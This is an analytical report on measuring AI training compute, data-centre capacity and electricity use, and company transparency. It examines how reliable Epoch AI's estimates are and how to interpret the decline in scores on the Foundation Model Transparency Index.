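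The grade depends on how much the staff had to assume. If they had to guess only the utilisation, the entry is still "confident", because the usual range is narrow. MedBERT, a medical model, is graded "likely" because its developers did not report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. An entry is usually "speculative" if the staff had to guess both the training time and the hardware.

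Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from mid-2025, has slightly different labels:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | Parameters and training tokens |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | Hardware, training time and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Secondhand reports of hardware and training time |
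| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Anthropic's remarks about the cost |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | None | Speculative | Better performance than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's larger stock of hardware |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o have the same compute estimate, but Meta published the inputs for Llama's, while GPT-4o's comes from test scores. If "low precision" means the same as "likely", GPT-4o's true compute could be anywhere from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁶, and the lower end is below the EU's threshold. The grades are also not always consistent. The list grades GPT-4 as "low precision", but the database's documentation uses it as the example of a "speculative" entry.

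A high grade also doesn't mean the evidence is independent. Grok-3's estimate has a high grade partly because Musk and xAI talked about their hardware. If they exaggerated, the estimate could be badly wrong and still look precise. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

The list has 33 models, and the staff name 22 more that they believe fall below 10²⁵ FLOP but cannot rule out. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure. Nine have the top grade, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An assessment that reported "33 models above the threshold" would therefore be relying heavily on judgement.

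The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute was Grok-3, in February 2025. That May, Epoch staff projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in their cautious scenario and 80 in their aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 projection will be hard to check because many of the developers involved have stopped publishing the information needed to count these models.

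### A circular argument

Compute estimates based on test scores are circular when used to study whether more compute makes models better. Suppose a closed model scores 80% on a test, and the curve relating scores to compute reaches 80% at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher records 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the model's compute. When another researcher later plots scores against compute, the model falls on the curve because its compute estimate came from that curve. With enough such points, the relationship between compute and capability will look much tighter than the evidence warrants, and it would look just as tight if the closed models had used only a tenth of the estimated compute.

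Epoch AI's documentation warns users to leave compute estimates based on test scores out of any analysis of test scores and compute, and its database records the method behind each estimate so that users can filter them. But the warning can easily get lost when one publication takes a figure from another. The AI Index's chart of American and Chinese training compute includes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from test scores. That is fine in a chart of compute alone, but the reasoning becomes circular if an assessment sets the chart beside one of rising test scores and concludes that the growth in compute explains the rise in scores.

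*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scale is the main source of progress at the frontier. For large closed models, the paper relies on estimated parameter and token counts from the website lifearchitect.ai. Repeating the analysis without these estimates was a sensible check, and scale was still the main source. The estimates are therefore largely ruled out as the cause of the result, but the repeat also leaves out many of the models that matter most. The evidence that compute improves capability is good for models with published figures, but for closed models at the frontier it is mostly an extrapolation.

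### Checking the estimates against later disclosures

The obvious way to test an estimate is to compare it with the true figure once the developer publishes it. Developers of closed models have published few such figures, but two partial checks are possible.

Disclosures by Inflection AI, a start-up, offer one check on Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Inflection published a figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its model Inflection-2 and later reported that the next version, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the estimate, because Inflection's staff may have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

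The other check concerns OpenAI's total stock of chips. In 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. OpenAI has since disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 386,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier number is 30% higher, and the units may explain part of the gap, since each older A100 counts as one GPU but only about a third of an H100. An error of that size is small for this field. However, Epoch AI did the conversion from power to chips itself, and a good estimate of a company's whole stock doesn't show how much of it went into any one model.

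### How many models have no estimate

The latest count comes from *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), which examined 62 models, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Fabricio Costa had set out to forecast AI progress but found the data inadequate. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a measurement by METR of how long a task they can complete.

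Costa chose the models himself and says they are not a census, so the figure of 19 in 27 doesn't apply to closed models in general. He also took most of his compute data from Epoch AI. Which models lack values matters more than the percentage that do, because they are the ones an assessment most needs to follow. He argues that treating the gaps as random turns the companies' disclosure habits into a statistical assumption. Such gaps are not new. In Epoch AI's figures for 2023, 44 of that year's 70 notable base models had a compute value.

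Even developers of open models rarely report their training compute in full. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 open models or groups of models against criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies' openness. Only two met the criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. Some developers gave a partial figure, such as the hours of chip time, without enough detail to meet it. Across successive releases, Islam and Zaman found six cases in which a developer began to meet a criterion on compute and ten in which a developer stopped meeting one. Outsiders can still estimate the training compute of these models because their size is public and the developer usually reports the amount of data.

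The gaps already affect Epoch AI's headline figures. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that a developer broke the record without announcing it. A rough calculation posted on the discussion forum LessWrong supports this. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, based on 300 megawatts of chips running at 40% utilisation for three months. Every input is an assumption, so the estimate cannot replace a database figure.

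### What the final training run leaves out

Even an exact figure would cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, generating artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. They could repeat the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), because both published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

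These percentages are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final run's share of computing operations is probably higher, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for the final run to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

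Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to interpret. The chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, a discrepancy that shows how little outsiders know about the true figure. At 10%, the 100,000 chips from the earlier example would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the original result. Because the developer would still occupy the same chips for the same time, a shift towards reinforcement learning can lower the recorded training compute without lowering the developer's costs.

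GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute being a misleading indicator of capability. Released in August 2025, it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks such as coding. According to Epoch AI, each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Before the new reasoning techniques, developers typically put 100 times as much compute into the initial training as into the later stages. Epoch AI's staff estimate that the techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training compute. In their example, a developer could spend $20 million on initial training instead of $200 million, with $2 million going to the later stages in either case.

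OpenAI's total computing budget for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An assessment that tracked only the final training run of OpenAI's newest model would have recorded a decline in training compute that year, even though the model's abilities and the research behind it both grew. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders would need reliable compute figures for both models to confirm that prediction.

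The savings also weaken fixed thresholds. If a developer can match the capabilities of a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with a tenth of the initial training, the new model could fall below the EU's threshold. Artificial training data are another difficulty, because a large model can write the text used to train a smaller one. Epoch AI's staff ask whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one, but they don't settle the question. If it should, an outsider would need to know the history of a developer's internal models as well as the size of the released one.

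The computing power of whole companies is becoming easier to estimate. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the power capacity that developers disclose, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind had 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). The top of the interval is less than three times the bottom for each of the five companies covered, compared with 100 times for a "likely" compute entry. Spending on computing can also be estimated. In a summary of its November 2026 research, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

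An assessment could track these company totals from year to year with much more confidence than the compute of individual models. But the totals combine research with answering users, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. An assessment also could not use them to determine whether a particular model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for individual models.

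## Measuring data centres and their electricity use from outside

The industry's total computing power is easier to estimate than the amount used to train one model, because chip sales and data centres are partly visible to outsiders. Publicly traded chip makers report their revenue every quarter, and a building that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide. Epoch AI keeps one database of chip sales and another of individual data centres, and can build much of both without asking AI developers for information.

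### From revenue to chips

The sales estimates start from a division:

chips ≈ revenue from AI chips / average price per chip

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database explains how its staff apply this to each chip maker. Nvidia, the largest, reports revenue from computing hardware separately from networking equipment. Its computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia's executives also tell investors roughly how much came from each generation of chip. The company rarely publishes prices, so Epoch AI's staff take them from press reports and analysts. They assume a price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 for an H100 or its successor, the H200.

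Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8% above his figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% below it.

Those errors are small, but the Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, staff found a programming error in January 2026, and correcting it pushed their Hopper count above Nvidia's own figure. They then raised their assumed prices, which cancelled almost all of the change. In effect, they fitted the Hopper estimate to Nvidia's disclosure, so only the Blackwell figure comes close to an independent test.

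Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that has to report its revenue. Epoch AI's staff estimate the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to an estimate of what the chip costs to make, based on the prices of silicon, memory and packaging. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. The staff consider any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, which gives a price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

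In November 2026 Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, put Broadcom's shipments for the third quarter at roughly 800,000 TPUs. A reader can get near that number with public inputs. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its fiscal third quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom has attributed 65–70% of such revenue to custom chips, and the bank HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of the custom-chip part in 2026:

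$16.7 billion × 0.675 × 0.78 ≈ $8.8 billion

That amount would buy about 730,000 TPU v7 chips at $12,000 each, Epoch AI's middle price estimate, or between 600,000 and 900,000 across its full price range. This is only a rough check, because the 65–70% figure comes from earlier years and Broadcom's fiscal quarter ends about two months before the calendar quarter.

An assessment that counts only chips can understate growth in computing power. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% in one quarter, but their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips are faster.

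### When Amazon published its own total

The largest known error in the sales database concerns Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs and mostly rents to Anthropic. Amazon doesn't report quarterly revenue from the chip, so in January 2026 Epoch AI's staff used two large Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi to estimate a total of 2.5 million chips. On 5 February Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million, and the staff adopted that number in March.

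Their first estimate was therefore about 1.8 times too high, which is more than the typical margin of about 1.5 times in either direction given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The staff estimated that the two sites held about a million chips together. The error probably came less from that estimate than from extrapolating it to the whole fleet, because they had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at the two sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. If Amazon had not mentioned the total in its results, the overcount might well still be in the database.

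A revised estimate can also look like growth. In January 2026 the staff asked experts about Google's TPU production and concluded that Google moves to new models faster than they had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

The database counts chips that makers have delivered, including some that don't yet have a building or power. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and it leaves out chips from smaller designers. Epoch AI's staff expect retirements to matter little while sales grow this fast, which seems right for now.

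### From cooling equipment to chips

Estimates of a single site's electricity use start from the heat it produces. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data centre database lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Building permits also help, as do the air quality permits that data centres in the United States normally need for their diesel generators. Applications for these air quality permits may include blueprints and the capacity of each generator.

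To turn fans into megawatts, Epoch AI's staff collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates that they provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%, which suggests that the model estimates the capacity of cooling towers well.

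Epoch AI's staff assume by default that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies such as Google. If the ratio here is no higher than that, the formula would allow at least 175 MW of IT power with this much cooling. *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each building. Spare towers could explain the difference, or the staff may have trusted other evidence more, but the entry doesn't give a reason. Anyone who wants to use the figure in an assessment should ask for one.

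### One building in Texas

The best-documented example is Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI's staff have six estimates of the total power of one building, some from direct reports and some from their cooling and chip models. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW, and the staff settled on 147. Of this, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assigns 103 MW to the computing equipment. The first building probably holds Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which each chip draws up to about 1,200 watts. The rest of the server and the network raise that by a factor of 1.74:

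103,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Epoch AI's entry lists about 50,000 chips, or 127,000 H100-equivalents, because each chip performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100.

The range is much wider for a site where cooling is the main evidence. The staff expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table shows that margin for the same building.

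| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 103 MW | 74 to 144 MW |
| Number of chips | 49,000 | 35,000 to 69,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 125,000 | 89,000 to 175,000 |

The table assumes that the staff have identified the chip correctly. If the building held the later B300, which draws about 1,400 watts, the same 103 MW would supply about 42,000 chips. At most sites nobody has announced the chip model, so the staff use their estimates of who owns which chips to infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. An error in the sales data can therefore carry over into the site data, so agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it seems.

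The cooling model's estimates have been good so far, with some reservations. They fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values available for comparison, but the staff had already tuned the model on those values, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

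The Abilene estimate relies less on outside observation than the satellite images suggest. The figure of 103 MW per building came from Crusoe, the company that built the campus. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, were ready. That is exactly six times 103, so it confirms Crusoe's number but doesn't test the cooling model. The images are useful mainly for timing, because they show when the roofs went on, when the chillers arrived, and when the trucks and construction equipment left. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings as running from 1 November 2026 because an earlier one took seven months from a similar stage of construction. A quarter of the campus's listed capacity of 1.02 million H100-equivalents depends on that guess about the date.

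### Sites, users and purposes that the methods miss

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's data centre database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. That is a large improvement on the 10–20% coverage behind the UN panel's figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from the sales database, which has its own errors.

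Even so, adding up the entries would not give reliable new country shares. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the staff accept smaller ones abroad to balance the coverage. The database also mostly leaves out facilities that opened before 2024. Many sites under 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips despite having no obvious fans outside.

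Public records are thinner in most other countries, and China is the most important gap. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the broker Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Satellites help measure individual sites, but a national total would require finding all of them first. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

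Images don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site and marks this "speculative". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and the contracts for a given building are often secret. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power has a wide range mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years, in gigawatts. Policymakers have to rely on the companies to learn how much computing goes into training new models rather than answering users.

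A second tracker, SemiAnalysis, would help, but an assessment can't easily use it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images but sells its model to companies. The Federation adds that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, so another team would have trouble repeating the work. The two trackers disagree about Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI lists it as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*, a comparison by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the inputs to SemiAnalysis's model.

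### From capacity to electricity

Capacity sets only an upper limit on electricity use. If all eight buildings at Abilene drew their full 147 MW each for a whole year, they would use 10.3 terawatt-hours (TWh). The real figure will be lower, because chips are sometimes idle and cooling runs below its peak for most of the year. Estimating consumption from capacity requires the average load, which neither satellite images nor company accounts contain.

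The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. The IEA calculates this total because nobody meters it directly, and its report *Energy and AI* (2025) describes the method. Analysts estimate how many servers are in use from the numbers shipped, multiply by the power each kind draws at a typical load, and add the electricity for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's method, which starts from chip sales, is similar, so the two share some weaknesses, above all their dependence on sales data.

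To separate AI from other computing, the IEA distinguishes conventional servers from accelerated servers, which have GPUs or similar chips. AI accounts for most of the growth in accelerated servers, so their electricity use is a reasonable approximation of AI's. But some accelerated servers run scientific simulations, and some AI work runs on ordinary processors. An assessment that quotes the result as "AI's electricity use" should add that qualification.

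Regulators could replace part of this modelling with meter readings, and the EU has begun to collect them. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report each year on their electricity, water, waste heat and use of renewable energy. The European Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU, and the regulation requires it and the member states to keep data on individual sites confidential. Operators can argue that competitors could infer a site's capacity and customers from its power use, but this argument is weaker where the cooling towers are already visible from above. Confidentiality also prevents the most useful check, which would be to compare Epoch AI's estimates with metered consumption. The reported data also don't separate AI from other computing.

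The US Energy Information Administration's regular statistics divide electricity sales into broad sectors and include most data centres in the commercial sector, without reporting them separately. The best-known official estimate is in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which puts data centres' use at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Congress requested the report, but its total is modelled from equipment shipments rather than measured.

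### What developers disclose

The developers could fill some of these gaps, but most have chosen not to. Researchers scored thirteen companies in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten that disclosed none of the key information on energy, carbon emissions or water: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other three companies scored were IBM, Meta and Writer.

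This count covers only the final training run of each company's flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defined the three indicators as the energy, carbon and water of that run, so a company can publish its total electricity use every year and still score zero on all three. Still, the indicators were not hard to satisfy. Wan and colleagues generally also gave credit to a developer that said it lacked the information and named the company that had it, such as a cloud provider. AI21 Labs had shown a year earlier that disclosure is possible, when it reported 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for training, but it gave no such figure in 2025.

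The UN panel lists the lack of standard environmental reporting among the gaps in its evidence. The figures that companies volunteer show why a standard matters. In August 2025 Google reported, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Google's engineers measured this carefully, including idle machines and data-centre overhead, which many outside estimates omit.

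However, total electricity use can't be calculated from the median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. A few long prompts may use vastly more, so the calculation needs the mean. It also needs the number of prompts, which Google didn't publish alongside the figure. If people sent a billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each, the prompts would use 0.09 TWh a year, about 0.02% of the IEA's total for data centres. If the mean were ten times the median, the result would be 0.9 TWh. Neither estimate includes images, video, AI answers in Google's search engine or model training.

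An assessment would need each company's metered electricity for AI over a year, divided at least into training, research and serving users. Companies would also need to follow the same rules for counting shared machines and rented capacity. Google publishes a yearly total for its data centres, which was about 31 TWh in 2024. But that total also covers search, YouTube and cloud customers, and outsiders cannot work out how much of it went to AI.

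## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the fall in company disclosure

The finding that ten companies disclosed nothing on energy, carbon or water comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores AI companies on how much they publish about their main foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions since October 2023, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index. Wan and colleagues, who produced the latest edition, call it one of the few measures of AI companies tracked over time, which makes it attractive for a stocktake.

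The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The published scores show that about two-thirds of the fall came from the researchers scoring a different set of companies.

### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. For example, developers can earn points for disclosing the size of their training data and the model's five largest government contracts.

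A company can write its own report, with an answer for each indicator, and seven did so in 2025. For the other six, Wan and colleagues searched for public information with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Two of the researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Every company received its draft scores, even if it had not written a report, and had a week to make a first response. Many then argued their case in emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

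An answer earns the point only if it is specific enough. Under the old rules, a company could get credit for describing a model's capabilities broadly, but since 2025 it has had to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. The information must be public, but a company can publish it for the first time in the report. The scorers judge whether an answer is complete but don't audit whether it is true.

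Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into its answers. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. This is a sensible way to fill in a questionnaire, but a company that disclosed as much in scattered documents could easily score lower.

### The three editions

For the 2023 edition, the researchers collected public information on ten companies. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the next edition, they kept the same indicators but asked the companies to write the reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that facts the companies published for that edition added 14.2 points to the average score, which was 58 and would otherwise have been about 44. This gain in public information was real but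 depended on the companies' cooperation.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. Wan and colleagues give it as 40 in their summary, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds it to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

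Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), how people use their models (25%), training compute (26%) and the models' effect on society (29%). Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run took. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. But all 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

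### How much of the fall is real

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The table gives their scores for both years. Some of the 2024 scores are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
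| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

The average for these nine fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the 17.2-point fall in the overall average. The rest of the fall came from changes in which companies took part. The five participants that left after 2024, including Microsoft and Stability AI, had averaged 62.6. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

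The researchers had also changed the rule for including a company. In 2024 they asked 19 developers for a report and scored only the 14 that agreed. xAI was one of the five left out. In 2025 only 7 of 23 agreed, but they also scored six that had not. Under the 2024 rule, the 2025 average would have been 54, just four points below the 2024 average.

The 2024 average was probably too high for the industry as a whole, since it covered only companies that volunteered. If the five missing companies had each scored 25, the 2025 average for reports that the researchers wrote, the 2024 average would have been 49.

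However, the nine-company average understates the decline for most of the companies. IBM and Writer improved greatly, but the other seven all lost points, and their average fell from 54.0 to 39.4. The median of the nine fell from 55 to 41. Companies such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, would matter most to an assessment of frontier AI. The average for the five members in the table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell from 49.6 to 38.4.

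Even for the same company, the 2024 and 2025 scores measure different things, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They made several stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They made some easier, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much the revision affected scores.

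Who writes a company's report also matters. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, more than twice the average of the others. Some of that gap is probably a real difference in openness. Six indicators depend on things that are public by nature, such as downloadable model weights. On these, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that the lack of a company-written report in itself lowers a company's score.

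The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1. But this comparison is also skewed, because it leaves out any company that stopped answering the questionnaire and so became less open in at least one respect.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing specific facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent for its new model. Meta had said it used 16,000 A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total chip hours. Mistral's fall in score is harder to interpret, because the researchers scored a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

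These examples show that some disclosure stopped, but they can't show the size of the decline. An assessment could safely report only that, of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points and two gained points under revised criteria. It should also take the scores from the charts, because the text by Wan and colleagues is inconsistent. The text gives Anthropic both 43 and 46 points, and Meta both 28 and 31, probably because some passages were written before the final scoring.

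### How the AI Index reports the fall

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index lists the result among the highlights of its chapter on responsible AI. The entry says that AI companies "grew less transparent this year" and gives the three averages of 37, 58 and 40. The section on transparency repeats the last two. Neither the entry nor the section mentions the revised indicators, the change in companies or the six reports that the researchers wrote. One chart uses the new groups of indicators, but its footnote still lists the old ones.

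The omission is surprising because CRFM is part of Stanford HAI, and Nestor Maslej has worked on both indexes. When Stanford HAI announced the results in December 2025, it told readers to keep the "change in criteria in mind". Within a few months, the institute published the figures in the AI Index without that warning. Anyone who took the averages from the AI Index for an international assessment would have no reason to suspect a problem.

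The AI Index also has evidence on openness that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. Using Epoch AI's database, Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only four had code under an open-source licence. The AI Index finds gaps in the reporting of dataset sizes too, and eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not disclose the size of their datasets.

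More recent evidence suggests that disclosure about data is still poor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights. None came with the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. This supports the claim that disclosure is low, but it can't show whether it has fallen.

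### Why silence is not random

Gaps can badly distort an average if companies decide what to publish after seeing their results. Suppose five companies measure how often their models fail a safety test, and each publishes its rate only if it is below 10%.

| | Failure rates | True average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2%, 4%, 9%, 15%, 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Second year | 3%, 5%, 10%, 16%, 21% | 11% | 4% |

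Every model became worse in the second year, but the published average improved because the third company stopped publishing. An assessment based only on the published figures would show progress.

Secrecy towards rivals tends to make published averages for size, compute and cost too low, because the developers with the largest and most expensive models have the most to protect. IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index to disclose what their model cost to build. IBM gave $10 million and Writer $7–8 million, an average of about $9 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

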